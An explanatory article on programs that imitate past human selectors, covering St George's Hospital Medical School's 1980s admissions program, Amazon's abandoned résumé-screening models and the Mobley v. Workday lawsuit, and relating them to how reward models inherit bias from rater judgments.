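# Selection algorithms that copied past human judges, and what they show about reward models

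## What is a program that copies selectors?

Universities, hospitals and employers often receive far more applications than they have places, so someone has to decide which applicants deserve a closer look. Since the 1970s, some institutions have tried to hand that first decision to a computer program that copies their staff's past choices. Both the best documented of these programs, which screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London, and the best known, a résumé-screening project that Amazon abandoned, put women at a disadvantage.

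The two cases are relevant to a newer kind of program, the reward model. Developers fit a reward model to records of which of two AI outputs a human rater chose. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) defines a higher score as meaning that those raters would be more likely to prefer the output. Developers then use the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. Lambert describes the full procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Like the admissions program, a reward model learns from people's judgments, so faults in those judgments may pass into the systems it helps to train.

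### From past decisions to a score

Most selection narrows the pool of applicants in stages. The Zucker School of Medicine in New York State receives more than 5,000 applications a year for a class of about 100. *Using artificial intelligence in medical school admissions screening* (Keir, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that faculty members screen all the applications, the school interviews 700 to 800 people and makes about 300 offers, and 99 students enrol. Companies can reject an even larger share at the first stage. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a large American firm whose recruiters turned away 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone. Most rejections happen at this paper stage, which is also the easiest to automate because the applicants' information is already on a form and the selectors' decision on every past applicant is on file.

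Suppose a small medical school wants to automate its selection of applicants and takes four old applications. For each one, it has an exam mark out of ten, the number of weeks the applicant volunteered in a hospital, and the decision.

| Applicant | Exam mark | Weeks of volunteering | Selectors' decision | Mark plus weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | Interview | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 | Interview | 10 |
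| C | 7 | 1 | Reject | 8 |
| D | 5 | 3 | Reject | 8 |

The exam mark and the weeks of volunteering are the *features*, the information the program may use. The selectors' decision is the *label*, which the program has to predict. A simple program multiplies each feature by a number, called its *weight*, and adds the results to get a *score*. Applicants whose score reaches a *cut-off* get an interview.

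The right weights, for this purpose, are whatever numbers reproduce the selectors' past decisions. Exam marks alone don't, since C has a better mark than B and the selectors took B. Counting each week of volunteering as two marks also fails, because A and D then tie on 11, and the selectors took A and refused D. But if each week counts as one mark, A and B score 10, C and D score 8, and a cut-off of 9 reproduces all four decisions. Fitting a model to data is this same search, which a computer carries out over thousands of applicants. Nobody has to ask the selectors why they liked volunteers, or find out whether volunteers make better doctors.

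Four decisions are not enough to determine the weights, though. If the exam mark has a weight of 1, any weight on volunteering between one third and two will reproduce them. With a weight of one half, the four applicants score 9.5, 8, 7.5 and 6.5, and a cut-off of 7.75 separates them correctly. A new applicant with an exam mark of 8 and no volunteering scores 8 under either set of weights, which is below the cut-off of 9 but above the cut-off of 7.75. Two programs can therefore match every past decision and still disagree about a new applicant. More past cases leave less room for such disagreement, which is one reason builders want thousands of them.

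Real programs differ from the toy mainly in size. Keir and colleagues fitted theirs to the decisions on 13,354 applicants, using 20 features that included test scores, hours of research and the date the applicant submitted the form. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023), in *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, turned each of 13,248 applications to a selective American university into 1,434 features, some of which recorded words that applicants had used to describe their hobbies and honours. Both teams replaced the single weighted sum with a large collection of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, so a feature can count for more in one kind of application than in another. The output is still a score, usually the estimated probability that the selectors would say yes.

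A score also doesn't need a single cut-off. Keir and colleagues set two, and the program rejected applicants below the lower one, invited those above the upper one, and left the rest to a human reader. Lee and colleagues proposed sorting applicants into ten pools by predicted probability, with people still reading every file.

### Judgments and outcomes as labels

The label in the example is a decision, but the school could instead have recorded a later outcome, such as whether each student passed the final examinations or how good a doctor each became. A program whose labels are people's past judgments is an *imitation model*, and its score estimates whether the selectors would have taken this applicant. A program whose labels are later outcomes estimates whether the applicant will do well. Most people would say that a school or firm wants the second estimate, but builders often use the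 first.

The main reason to train a program on past decisions rather than outcomes is that every applicant has a decision and few have an outcome. Li and colleagues built their models from data on nearly 49,000 applicants, all of whom had an interview decision on record. Only those the firm interviewed could have a hiring result, and just 296 had a job-performance rating. Similarly, five years of admissions at Zucker gave Keir and colleagues 22,258 usable decisions, while five classes of about 100 make only about 500 students. Outcomes also take longer to observe, since a decision is on file within months but a medical career takes years to go well or badly.

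Whether an outcome is recorded also depends on the selector's decision. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records could show who was right when a program would have refused someone the loan officers accepted, but not when it would have lent to someone they refused, because that person never received a loan. Outcome data are therefore scarcest for people who were rejected, who are the people a prejudiced selector would have wronged.

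There are ways around this, but they require assumptions. Li and colleagues used the results of applicants the firm interviewed to estimate how similar applicants it didn't interview would have fared. That works only if the recruiters had no relevant information that is missing from the data. This assumption is reasonable at a firm where recruiters see little beyond a standard form, but much less reasonable for a judge who has watched the defendant in court.

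Using outcomes as labels also means arguing about what makes a good doctor. Keir and colleagues considered later honours, board scores and specialty placements as labels but decided against them, partly because there were too few students and partly because there is no agreed measure of a good doctor. The qualities that make an excellent pathologist may make a terrible surgeon. A school that copies its selectors can skip this argument because their decisions already reflect some view of what makes a good doctor, and the program reproduces that view without anyone having to state it.

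Some labels fall between a human judgment and a measure of job performance. Li and colleagues' main models predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. At the firm they studied, being hired depends on a vote by the hiring team and on the applicant's acceptance. The label is therefore largely a second judgment by better-informed people, made well before there is any evidence of how the person does the job.

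Decision labels are common in research on using AI to choose doctors for specialist training. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation*, a 2025 review by Sumner, Howell and colleagues, found twelve published studies. Nine predicted the results of selection, mostly interview invitations or places on a ranked list, and only one of those nine also listed a later achievement as a target. This is a small literature from a single profession, and commercial hiring tools are more mixed. According to Li and colleagues, the newer tools draw on records of job performance as well as records of hiring.

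The same distinction applies to reward models. Lambert summarizes the ordinary kind with the question "How good is this whole answer?", and its labels are raters' preferences. Developers can also train a model on whether answers were correct, but only for tasks where somebody can check, such as mathematics problems.

### Agreement, the usual test

The natural check on an imitation model is *agreement*: how often, or how closely, its verdicts match those of the people it copies. The standard method is to set some past cases aside, fit the program to the rest, and compare its verdicts on the unseen cases with the selectors' decisions. Keir and colleagues held back 4,452 applicants. Their program matched the interview decision for 88 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent of the cases it had been fitted to. Such a drop is normal, so agreement on the fitting data overstates how well a program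 will match selectors on new cases.

Accuracy on unseen cases can also overstate how well a program copies selectors. In the data that Lee and colleagues used, the university admitted about 11.5 per cent of applicants, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the selectors 88.5 per cent of the time. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017) fitted a program to three years of decisions by a graduate admissions chair, and the program matched the chair's decisions in 85.5 per cent of test cases. Yet it picked out only 42 per cent of the people the chair had admitted, and the chair had rejected about two thirds of those it would have admitted.

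More careful reports therefore split agreement into separate measures. The program built by Keir and colleagues picked 74 per cent of the applicants the selectors had invited, and the selectors had invited 63 per cent of the applicants it picked. Another measure is how often a program ranks a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and an imitation of the recruiters that Li and colleagues built for comparison with their other models scored 77 per cent. Lee and colleagues compared their program with the rule it was meant to replace, which sorted applicants by standardized test scores. The program's top group included more of the people eventually admitted than a group of the same size chosen by test scores.

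These numbers measure how closely a program matches the selectors, not whether the selectors were right. A program can score high by copying a prejudiced panel just as it can by copying a fair one. It is also unclear how high the figures should be. Keir and colleagues plotted a season's interview decisions against the total scores given by the school's own evaluators, and found a middle range in which about half the applicants were invited. In that range, a program that knew only the total could do no better than chance. Keir and colleagues did not want a perfect match, because the program would then have learned each screener's quirks along with the school's general standards. The Association of American Medical Colleges report *AI will now read your medical school application* calls matching the humans "an ironic measure of success", given that the schools had hoped to improve on them.

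### Two hopes

Schools and firms build these programs to save labour and remove inconsistency. Keir and colleagues estimate that the Zucker School's first screening takes about 1,665 hours a year, at 20 minutes per application. AAMC cites an estimate of more than 6,000 hours of faculty time at New York University's medical school. Zucker now uses a program for the first reading, which has reduced the number of applications that reach its committee from 5,000 to between 1,500 and 2,000.

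Inconsistency troubles admissions staff at least as much. One reader favours research, another community service, and a third a Harvard degree; the same reader may also treat the five-hundredth essay differently from the first. A fixed program always gives the same form the same score, so it applies one standard to everybody, whether or not that standard is a good one. Keir and colleagues warn that reducing the variation between screeners does not reduce a bias shared across the whole institution, and may make it worse. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, had already described how flawed data can let an algorithm inherit "the prejudices of prior decision makers".

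People had both hopes for these programs from the start. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean who wrote the program at St George's, wanted to spare himself and his colleagues from reading applications and to give every applicant the same evaluation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a test of agreement persuaded the school's administrators that the program could replace its human selectors.

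## What did the St George's admissions program do?

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School had about 150 places a year and roughly twelve applicants for each. Staff rejected about three quarters of the applicants from the written form alone and interviewed the rest, of whom about 70 per cent received an offer. Most rejections therefore happened at the first reading. These proportions come from *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, and IEEE Spectrum gives nearly the same ones. The editorial puts the number of applicants at 2,000 a year, and IEEE Spectrum puts it at 2,500. On the lower figure, the school interviewed about 500 people a year.

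### A program fitted by hand

Franglen began the program in the 1970s by studying how he and the other selectors made their choices. He wrote rules that turned the details on an application form into a score, compared the scores with the selection panel's gradings, and kept adjusting the rules to bring the two closer. In 1979 the program and the human selectors both graded that year's applicants, with a match of 90 to 95 per cent.

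Franglen did the same kind of fitting as in the example of the four applicants, but by hand, not by machine learning in today's sense. Later retellings sometimes obscure this, as when the Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination* describes a program "trained from a sample data set of past screenings". Franglen may have taken some of his weights from admission figures, since he later told colleagues that the rules came from data on earlier admissions. But a person wrote each rule into the program, where another person could have read it. The program was still an imitation model, because its target was the panel's gradings.

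It isn't clear what the 90 to 95 per cent measured. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation with the panel's gradings, as does Younge (1995) in *Figure it out*, a Times Higher Education article. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and it can be high even when one set is consistently harsher than the other. IEEE Spectrum describes how often the program and the panel agreed, which would be a count of matching grades or verdicts. If it was a count of verdicts, the two disagreed on 100 to 200 applicants in every 2,000, and a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel about three quarters of the time. Lowry and Macpherson's wording, from 1988, is earlier and probably safer. On either reading, the test could not reveal a prejudice that the panel held.

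By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist who was then a senior lecturer at the school, dated its introduction to 1982 in a 2020 blog post. He recalled that before the school formally adopted the program, a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong.

### How names and sex changed the score

The national application form for British medical schools, from the Universities' Central Council on Admissions, had no question about race at the time. St George's inferred each applicant's ethnicity from surname and place of birth. Both are *proxies*, features that carry information about a sensitive trait. The applicant's score depended partly on whether they were classified as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian".

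It is unclear whether the program or a member of staff sorted applicants into groups. IEEE Spectrum describes the algorithm as classifying applicants by name and birthplace, but Collier remembers questions about the applicant's sex and ethnicity on the screen, and an administrator who could change the answers. If Collier is right, a member of staff probably used the name and birthplace on each of around 2,000 forms a year to decide which group the applicant belonged to.

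The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race discrimination law, later investigated the program. According to IEEE Spectrum, it found that a non-European name alone could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average.

Collier saw the effect in November 1986. By his account, he noticed William Evans, a junior administrator, entering application forms into the program. Collier asked Evans to mark the applicant on the screen as "male/Caucasian", and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the same applicant to "female/non Caucasian", and the score became 37. Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second would not. Collier had run a *swap test*, changing only the applicant's sensitive traits and checking whether the score changed.

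The two scores differ by 18 points, the sum of the Commission's weights of 15 and 3. Collier's scores and the Commission's weights therefore seem to describe the same rules, under which the program added points against an applicant and a higher score was worse. This is an inference from two separate accounts. In IEEE Spectrum's account, the program subtracted the points, which would have taken the applicant from 19 down to 1. Treating the weights as added penalties also gives scores for the two combinations that Collier did not try.

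| Entry for the same applicant | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Male, Caucasian | 19 | Collier's recollection |
| Female, Caucasian | 22 | Inferred: 19 plus 3 |
| Male, non-Caucasian | 34 | Inferred: 19 plus 15 |
| Female, non-Caucasian | 37 | Collier's recollection |

Collier changed sex and ethnicity together, so his test could not separate their effects. Evans told him that the program weighed much more heavily against non-Caucasian applicants than against women, which fits a penalty five times as large. The two scores also don't show whether this applicant would have lost the interview as a white woman, because the cut-off could have been anywhere between 19 and 37.

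The match is only limited evidence. Collier published the two scores 34 years after he saw them, and long after the Commission had reported, so its findings may have influenced his memory. The three points for women were also an average, which need not apply exactly to any one applicant. Still, the Commission's finding that the program penalized both groups doesn't depend on Collier's figures.

### Who knew, and when

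Several people at St George's had a chance to stop the program before November 1986, including the committee that Collier says approved it. A few years into the program's use, staff who were worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants prompted an internal review. According to IEEE Spectrum, the reviewers noticed that the program took account of name and place of birth. Franglen assured them that these rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The rules probably did come from past admissions, but a 15-point penalty was not marginal if it could move an applicant from 19 to 34.

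Evans raised the matter in 1984. Collier quotes a confidential internal memo in which Evans's line manager told him that these "matters should be kept confidential", in case Collier, who had a known interest in racial questions, heard of them. The Commission also recorded that the program's operator had warned a superior and that no action followed, so this part of the story doesn't rest on Collier's memory alone.

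Meanwhile, Collier had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed, and guessed that it was the score that had got them an interview. He wrote four letters to the dean, Richard West, asking how the school selected its students. He remembers one reply, which did not answer the question, and a conversation in a corridor in which West told him that he wouldn't understand the program and that everything was under close review.

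Franglen came into the office while Collier was still looking at the two scores. When Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse". Only Collier reported the remark, and he took it as an admission. Franglen could have meant that he had already reduced the penalties, in which case he had looked at them and decided to keep some. He could also have meant that the human selectors had been harsher than the program.

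The next day Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at St George's who had worked with him on discrimination for years, wrote to the Commission. They sent copies to West and to the Equal Opportunities Commission, which dealt with sex discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson say the two men approached the Commission in December 1986, a few weeks later than Collier implies. Accounts also differ on how the two men found out. Collier remembers only the open door, while IEEE Spectrum says they had heard about the internal review.

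According to Younge, the school said in its defence that it had no idea the program contained a racial element, and that nobody had raised the point with it when the program came up for review. That is hard to reconcile with IEEE Spectrum's account of the review or with Evans's warning, but it may be true of some senior staff. Lowry and Macpherson report that one of the Commission's main criticisms was that many staff did not know what was in the program, while those who did know failed to report the bias. On their account, the ignorance was real but avoidable, because anyone with access could have repeated Collier's test in a minute or two.

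### The Commission's finding

The Commission's report, published in February 1988, concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds, contrary to the Race Relations Act 1976. Its evidence showed that the program had also disadvantaged women. "Direct" discrimination means treating people worse because of their race, rather than applying a neutral rule that happens to exclude more of one group.

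According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge gives the same number but applies it to a single year and to non-Caucasian applicants only. Sixty is 3 per cent of the applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500, so it may have wrongly refused one interview for every eight or so that it granted. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 would have received offers. Collier recalls that the school used the program for four years, which at the same rate would mean up to 240 lost interviews. These are all upper estimates, because 60 was the most the Commission thought likely.

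The Commission could have served the school with a formal notice ordering it to stop discriminating, but decided not to. St George's had cooperated fully with the inquiry. It scrapped the program, brought in new procedures, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three previously unsuccessful applicants. The Commission also made recommendations to other schools, including that the national form should ask about ethnic origin. The central admissions body began collecting that information in autumn 1989.

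Collier, who reported the program with Burke, writes that colleagues ostracized him, accused him of bringing the school into disrepute, and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. He became a professor several years later and eventually received a public apology, but Burke never became a professor. Gulliver (2019) writes in a Camden New Journal column, *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, that Burke's role at St George's shrank after he and Collier published their research on London's medical schools.

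### Selection by people at other schools

That research appeared in the journal Medical Education earlier in 1986, before either man knew what the program did. City St George's gives the same order of events in *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, its tribute to Burke, who died in December 2025. Collier and Burke took the names of students sitting their final examinations in June 1982, 1983 and 1984 at eleven London medical schools. They classed each name as European or non-European (African, Asian or Arabic), and checked photographs where they could. They counted doubtful names as European, so their figures for the non-European group are probably low.

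At St George's, 12 per cent of the students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. The Royal Free had the highest share, which Gulliver puts at 14 per cent and the Commission's report at 16. St George's was near the top in every account. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

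Human selectors chose the students counted in these figures, at St George's as at Westminster. A British medical course takes at least five years, so students who sat their finals between 1982 and 1984 had started by the autumn of 1979, before the program took over the screening. The 12 per cent is therefore not evidence in the program's favour. At most, the figures suggest that the panel Franglen copied was less exclusive than most in London, and the program still penalized applicants for their names.

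Once the program was running, the school could have missed the problem partly because many ethnic minority students still got in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after examination results are out. According to Younge, 37 per cent of non-Caucasian students had come in this way, compared with 11 per cent of Caucasian students. Many minority applicants had thus found no place in the ordinary round and then got the grades. They made the student body look diverse, so anyone who judged the school by counting its students would have seen little wrong.

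Counting students has a more basic weakness, which also applies to Collier and Burke's survey. Westminster's 5 per cent could reflect prejudice, or who applied there and with what grades. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, point out that the survey could not show discrimination because it did not compare applicants with equivalent qualifications. They had made this comparison for applicants from 1981, and found that those with non-European surnames were less likely to get in even after allowing for academic record.

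Their 1995 study is the best evidence on how British medical schools selected at the time. It followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990, after the St George's inquiry, to at least one of five English medical schools. Most candidates had used all five choices on the national form, so the team could also track their applications to other schools, and the results cover all 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom. The main analysis covered the 5,553 British nationals and tested which of 30 facts about them, including examination grades, type of school and date of application, predicted a place.

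White applicants had 1.46 times the odds of acceptance of comparable applicants from ethnic minorities. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a white applicant had a 50 per cent chance of a place, a comparable minority applicant had about a 41 per cent chance. In the team's earlier study of 1986 applicants, when St George's was still using its program, the ratio was 2.7. At that ratio, the minority applicant's chance would have been about 27 per cent. The two studies' methods were not identical, but a fall of that size probably reflects a real improvement.

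McManus and colleagues then examined what the selectors were responding to by adding five facts to the analysis: whether the applicant had a non-European surname, where the applicant, the parents and the grandparents were born, and whether the applicant had learned English after the age of three. Only the surname mattered, with an odds ratio of 1.68, and once the analysis included it, ethnic origin made no further difference. The researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, so they couldn't rule out every innocent explanation. But weaker English or a thinner list of activities could explain the result only if those weaknesses followed surname more closely than ethnicity. The team concluded that selectors were using surnames to identify applicants' ethnic origin and discriminate against them, as Franglen's program had done with an explicit rule.

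A non-European surname significantly lowered the chance of an offer at 12 of the 28 schools. The estimated effect was also negative at 15 of the other 16, though none of those results was individually distinguishable from chance. McManus and colleagues suspected that most of the harm occurred at shortlisting, the stage that St George's had automated. Most people applied before taking their A-levels, the school-leaving examinations, so selectors relied on grades predicted by teachers. Those grades predicted the final results equally well for minority and white applicants, but white applicants received offers more often than minority applicants with the same predicted grades.

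The national results differ from St George's on the treatment of women. McManus and colleagues found no disadvantage for female applicants in their studies of 1981, 1986 and 1990. The St George's panel may have been unusual in penalizing women, or a three-point penalty at one school may have been too small to show up in national data. Franglen's program copied one particular group of selectors, so a program fitted to selectors elsewhere might have had the penalty for names without the one for women.

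Aneez Esmail, a doctor at Manchester University, and the Labour MP Dawn Primarolo published a second study on the same day in 1995. Hall (1995), in *Medical schools 'favour whites'*, reported their finding that minority applicants with the highest A-level grades did well, but that among those with lower grades white applicants were twice as likely to get a place. They judged that ten schools probably did not discriminate. Peter Richards, a co-author of the McManus study who also chaired the council of medical school deans, told Hall that in his personal view the discrimination was unconscious. Nobody could easily test that view on a human panel, whose members might not know why they had put a form aside. At St George's the penalty was a number in a program, so Collier had been able to find it by changing two entries on one form, whereas McManus and colleagues needed thousands of applications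 and a statistical model to detect a similar preference nationally.

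## What happened to Amazon's résumé-screening models?

Almost everything known about Amazon's résumé-screening models comes from one Reuters investigation published in October 2018, whereas St George's faced an official inquiry. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously.

### Five hundred models

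Amazon began the work in 2014 at its engineering hub in Edinburgh, with a team that grew to about a dozen people. The company was about to hire heavily, and its workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the time of Dastin's report, to 575,700. The team wanted software to search the web for people worth recruiting. One of Dastin's sources said the ideal was an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire. The programs gave each candidate one to five stars, much as customers rate products on Amazon.

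The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each one to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. If every model gave every term its own weight, there would be 25 million weights, whereas Franglen had written his rules by hand. The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

By 2015 Amazon had realized that its models did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for software development and other technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Only one of the five sources mentioned the verbs, so that detail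 is less certain than the others.

Dastin does not report whether the penalties were a fraction of a star or several stars, how many of the 500 models had them, or how the team discovered them. He also does not mention any entry for the applicant's sex, which St George's had recorded directly, but words in the résumés served as proxies for it.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models might still find other ways of sorting candidates that could prove discriminatory. Someone checking a list of 50,000 terms for signs of an applicant's sex would notice "women's", but would probably miss the verb "executed".

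### Why the project ended

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope for the project. Many retellings give bias as the only reason. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman (2018) wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union that Amazon had dropped the project after just a year, once it was clear that programmers could not fix the problem. But Dastin's dates suggest that Amazon kept the team going for a year or more after it knew about the bias.

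Dastin's sources also said that problems with the underlying data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and that the results were close to random. Amazon would have had good reason to abandon the models even if they had treated men and women identically.

Near-random results are compatible with a consistent penalty against women, because a score can be mostly noise and still include a small deduction that always falls on the same group. Such a score would be a poor copy of anybody's judgment, unlike the scores from Franglen's program. One possible reason for the difference is that Amazon's models learned from people who had applied to the company, while the team wanted to use them on people it found online, whose profiles may have looked different. Dastin's sources do not discuss this.

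### Whether recruiters used the ratings

Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, but it did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

These statements are compatible if recruiters used the rankings to find people to approach, but judged applicants in other ways. Recruiters would then have passed over a woman with a low rating without her ever knowing. Amazon may also have used "evaluate" narrowly, to mean deciding on a candidate from the score alone.

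Later accounts tend to drop these qualifications, whether they describe the tool as used or unused. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* describes a tool that Amazon used from 2014 to early 2017 to review résumés and select candidates. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) reports Amazon as having said that the algorithm was never actually used, which is more than Amazon said. Dastin does not estimate how many women lost a chance of a job, so the case has no figure comparable to the 60 applicants a year at St George's.

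### The missing label

Dastin writes that Amazon's models learned from patterns in past résumés, but he never says what they had to predict about each one. The usual lesson, that the models learned to discriminate by copying the company's past hiring decisions, may be right, but he does not report it.

Other writers fill this gap differently. Privacy International says the tool was based on Amazon's previous hiring decisions, and *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) says the model learned, from hiring data, that men were more likely to be hired. Goodman instead says Amazon fed the software the résumés of its existing engineers. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) also says the training data came from the company's own workforce, and adds that the model associated non-white candidates with a lack of success, although Dastin's report contains nothing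 about race. All four accounts rely on the Reuters investigation, so they are not independent evidence about the label.

If the label was a recruiter's or manager's decision, Amazon had built imitation models like Franglen's. Such a model would learn to mark down the word "women's" if Amazon had accepted people with that word on their résumés less often than otherwise similar people. A shortage of women among the applicants would not be enough by itself, because if Amazon had accepted men and women with similar résumés at the same rate, the word would not have helped to predict the decision, except by chance. A chance correlation could have arisen because the training data for one job in one city may have contained the word only a few times.

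If the models instead looked for résumés like those of existing engineers, they could have learned the penalty from a mostly male workforce even if no decision had been unfair. The word "women's" would be rare in the engineers' résumés because few of the engineers were women. Goodman describes the project this way and argues that such software is virtually certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

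Even if Amazon's models were trained on past hiring decisions, that would not prove that its recruiters were prejudiced. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* distinguishes two reasons a company might have hired mostly men. Its decisions may have been a poor measure of how good the candidates were, or the candidates may really have differed, for instance because women had been discouraged from pursuing technical work. A model trained on the decisions could mark women down in either case.

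Dastin reports that Amazon's models gave little weight to skills that nearly every applicant listed. This doesn't settle whether the models were trained on Amazon's decisions to accept or reject applicants. A model of those decisions would give such skills little weight because they don't help to separate the two groups, but programs that match documents by similarity also commonly discount words that appear in most documents. It would help to know whether women made up a smaller share of Amazon's technical hires than of its technical applicants, but Dastin says that Amazon does not disclose how many of its technical staff are women.

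The Amazon case is good evidence that a model built from mostly male records can penalize words associated with women, even when it isn't given the applicant's sex. St George's is much better evidence that a program can copy its selectors' discrimination, because we know its program was built to match the panel's gradings.

### Amazon's later tools

Amazon kept working on automated screening. In 2018 one of Dastin's sources said that the company still used a "much-watered down version" of the engine for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was making a second attempt at automated screening, with a focus on diversity. An internal paper from 2021, later obtained by the news site Recode, described a program called Automated Applicant Evaluation. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Amazon’s Sexist Hiring Bot is Back with a Twist*, Amazon trained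 it on current employees' performance reviews, their résumés and the assessments they had taken when they applied. Performance reviews are closer to a measure of job performance than recruiters' decisions are, but they are still managers' judgments, and they exist only for people Amazon hired. In *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign*, the recruitment trade publication ERE quotes the paper, in which Amazon concluded that its own program was about as precise as the manual process and showed no "adverse impact", the American legal term for a practice that selects one group at a markedly lower rate.

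Amazon now says that for some roles machine learning moves candidates forward without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and that all other résumés go to recruiters. The software can thus speed applicants through this stage but, unlike Franglen's program, can't reject anyone by itself. A hidden penalty would still keep some applicants off the faster route. Amazon separately reports that candidates who reach interview through its matching technology are 24 per cent more likely to get a positive result in their first round. Interviewers decide that result, so the figure measures their agreement with the software, not job performance. In April 2026 Amazon presented Connect Talent, which CGTN (2026) describes as software that helps other businesses screen applicants and can interview them without human intervention.

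### *Mobley v. Workday*

Applicants rarely learn that a program has scored them, which makes it difficult to sue. The main American lawsuit over such scoring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Workday sells recruitment software to employers. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected for all of them, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that its name could have indicated his race. The women's colleges in Dastin's account could have indicated an applicant's sex in the same way.

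The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and so may reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this. It told Reuters that its technology looks only at job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). The case involves three features, which Workday says came from two companies and learned from different data. One compares a résumé with the job posting, which can be done without using anyone's past decisions. As with Amazon, the public doesn't know whether the programs are imitation models.

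Judge Rita Lin has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but she has let the plaintiffs argue "disparate impact", meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for this step is typically low. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. She has ruled only on which claims can proceed, not on whether the software discriminated.

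More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings that Workday opposed this request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the collective's members, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. The court will hear both motions on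 9 March 2027.

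## How does bias pass from past decisions into a model?

If selectors marked a group down, the model that best reproduces their decisions marks it down too. Deleting the applicant's group from the data may remove only part of the penalty.

### A penalty in the labels

Suppose selectors score each applicant on merit, then subtract 15 points if the applicant belongs to a particular group. The Commission for Racial Equality found a penalty of this size for non-European names at St George's, though there a lower score was better. The group makes up 20 per cent of applicants and has the same average merit as the rest. A model has to predict the selectors' scores from an accurate measure of merit and a field recording each applicant's group.

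Among applicants whose merit is 60, the selectors gave 60 to those outside the group and 45 to those in it. A model can match both scores by giving the group field a weight of −15. If it ignores the field, it has to predict the same score for all of them, and the best choice is the average, 57. That is 3 points too low for the four fifths of these applicants who are outside the group and 12 points too high for the fifth who are in it. The usual fitting method, least squares, minimizes the average squared error, which is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 144 = 36 without the group field and zero with it. The same is true at every other level of merit, so the fitted model has the full 15-point penalty. Inconsistent selectors would add the same error to both models and leave the comparison unchanged.

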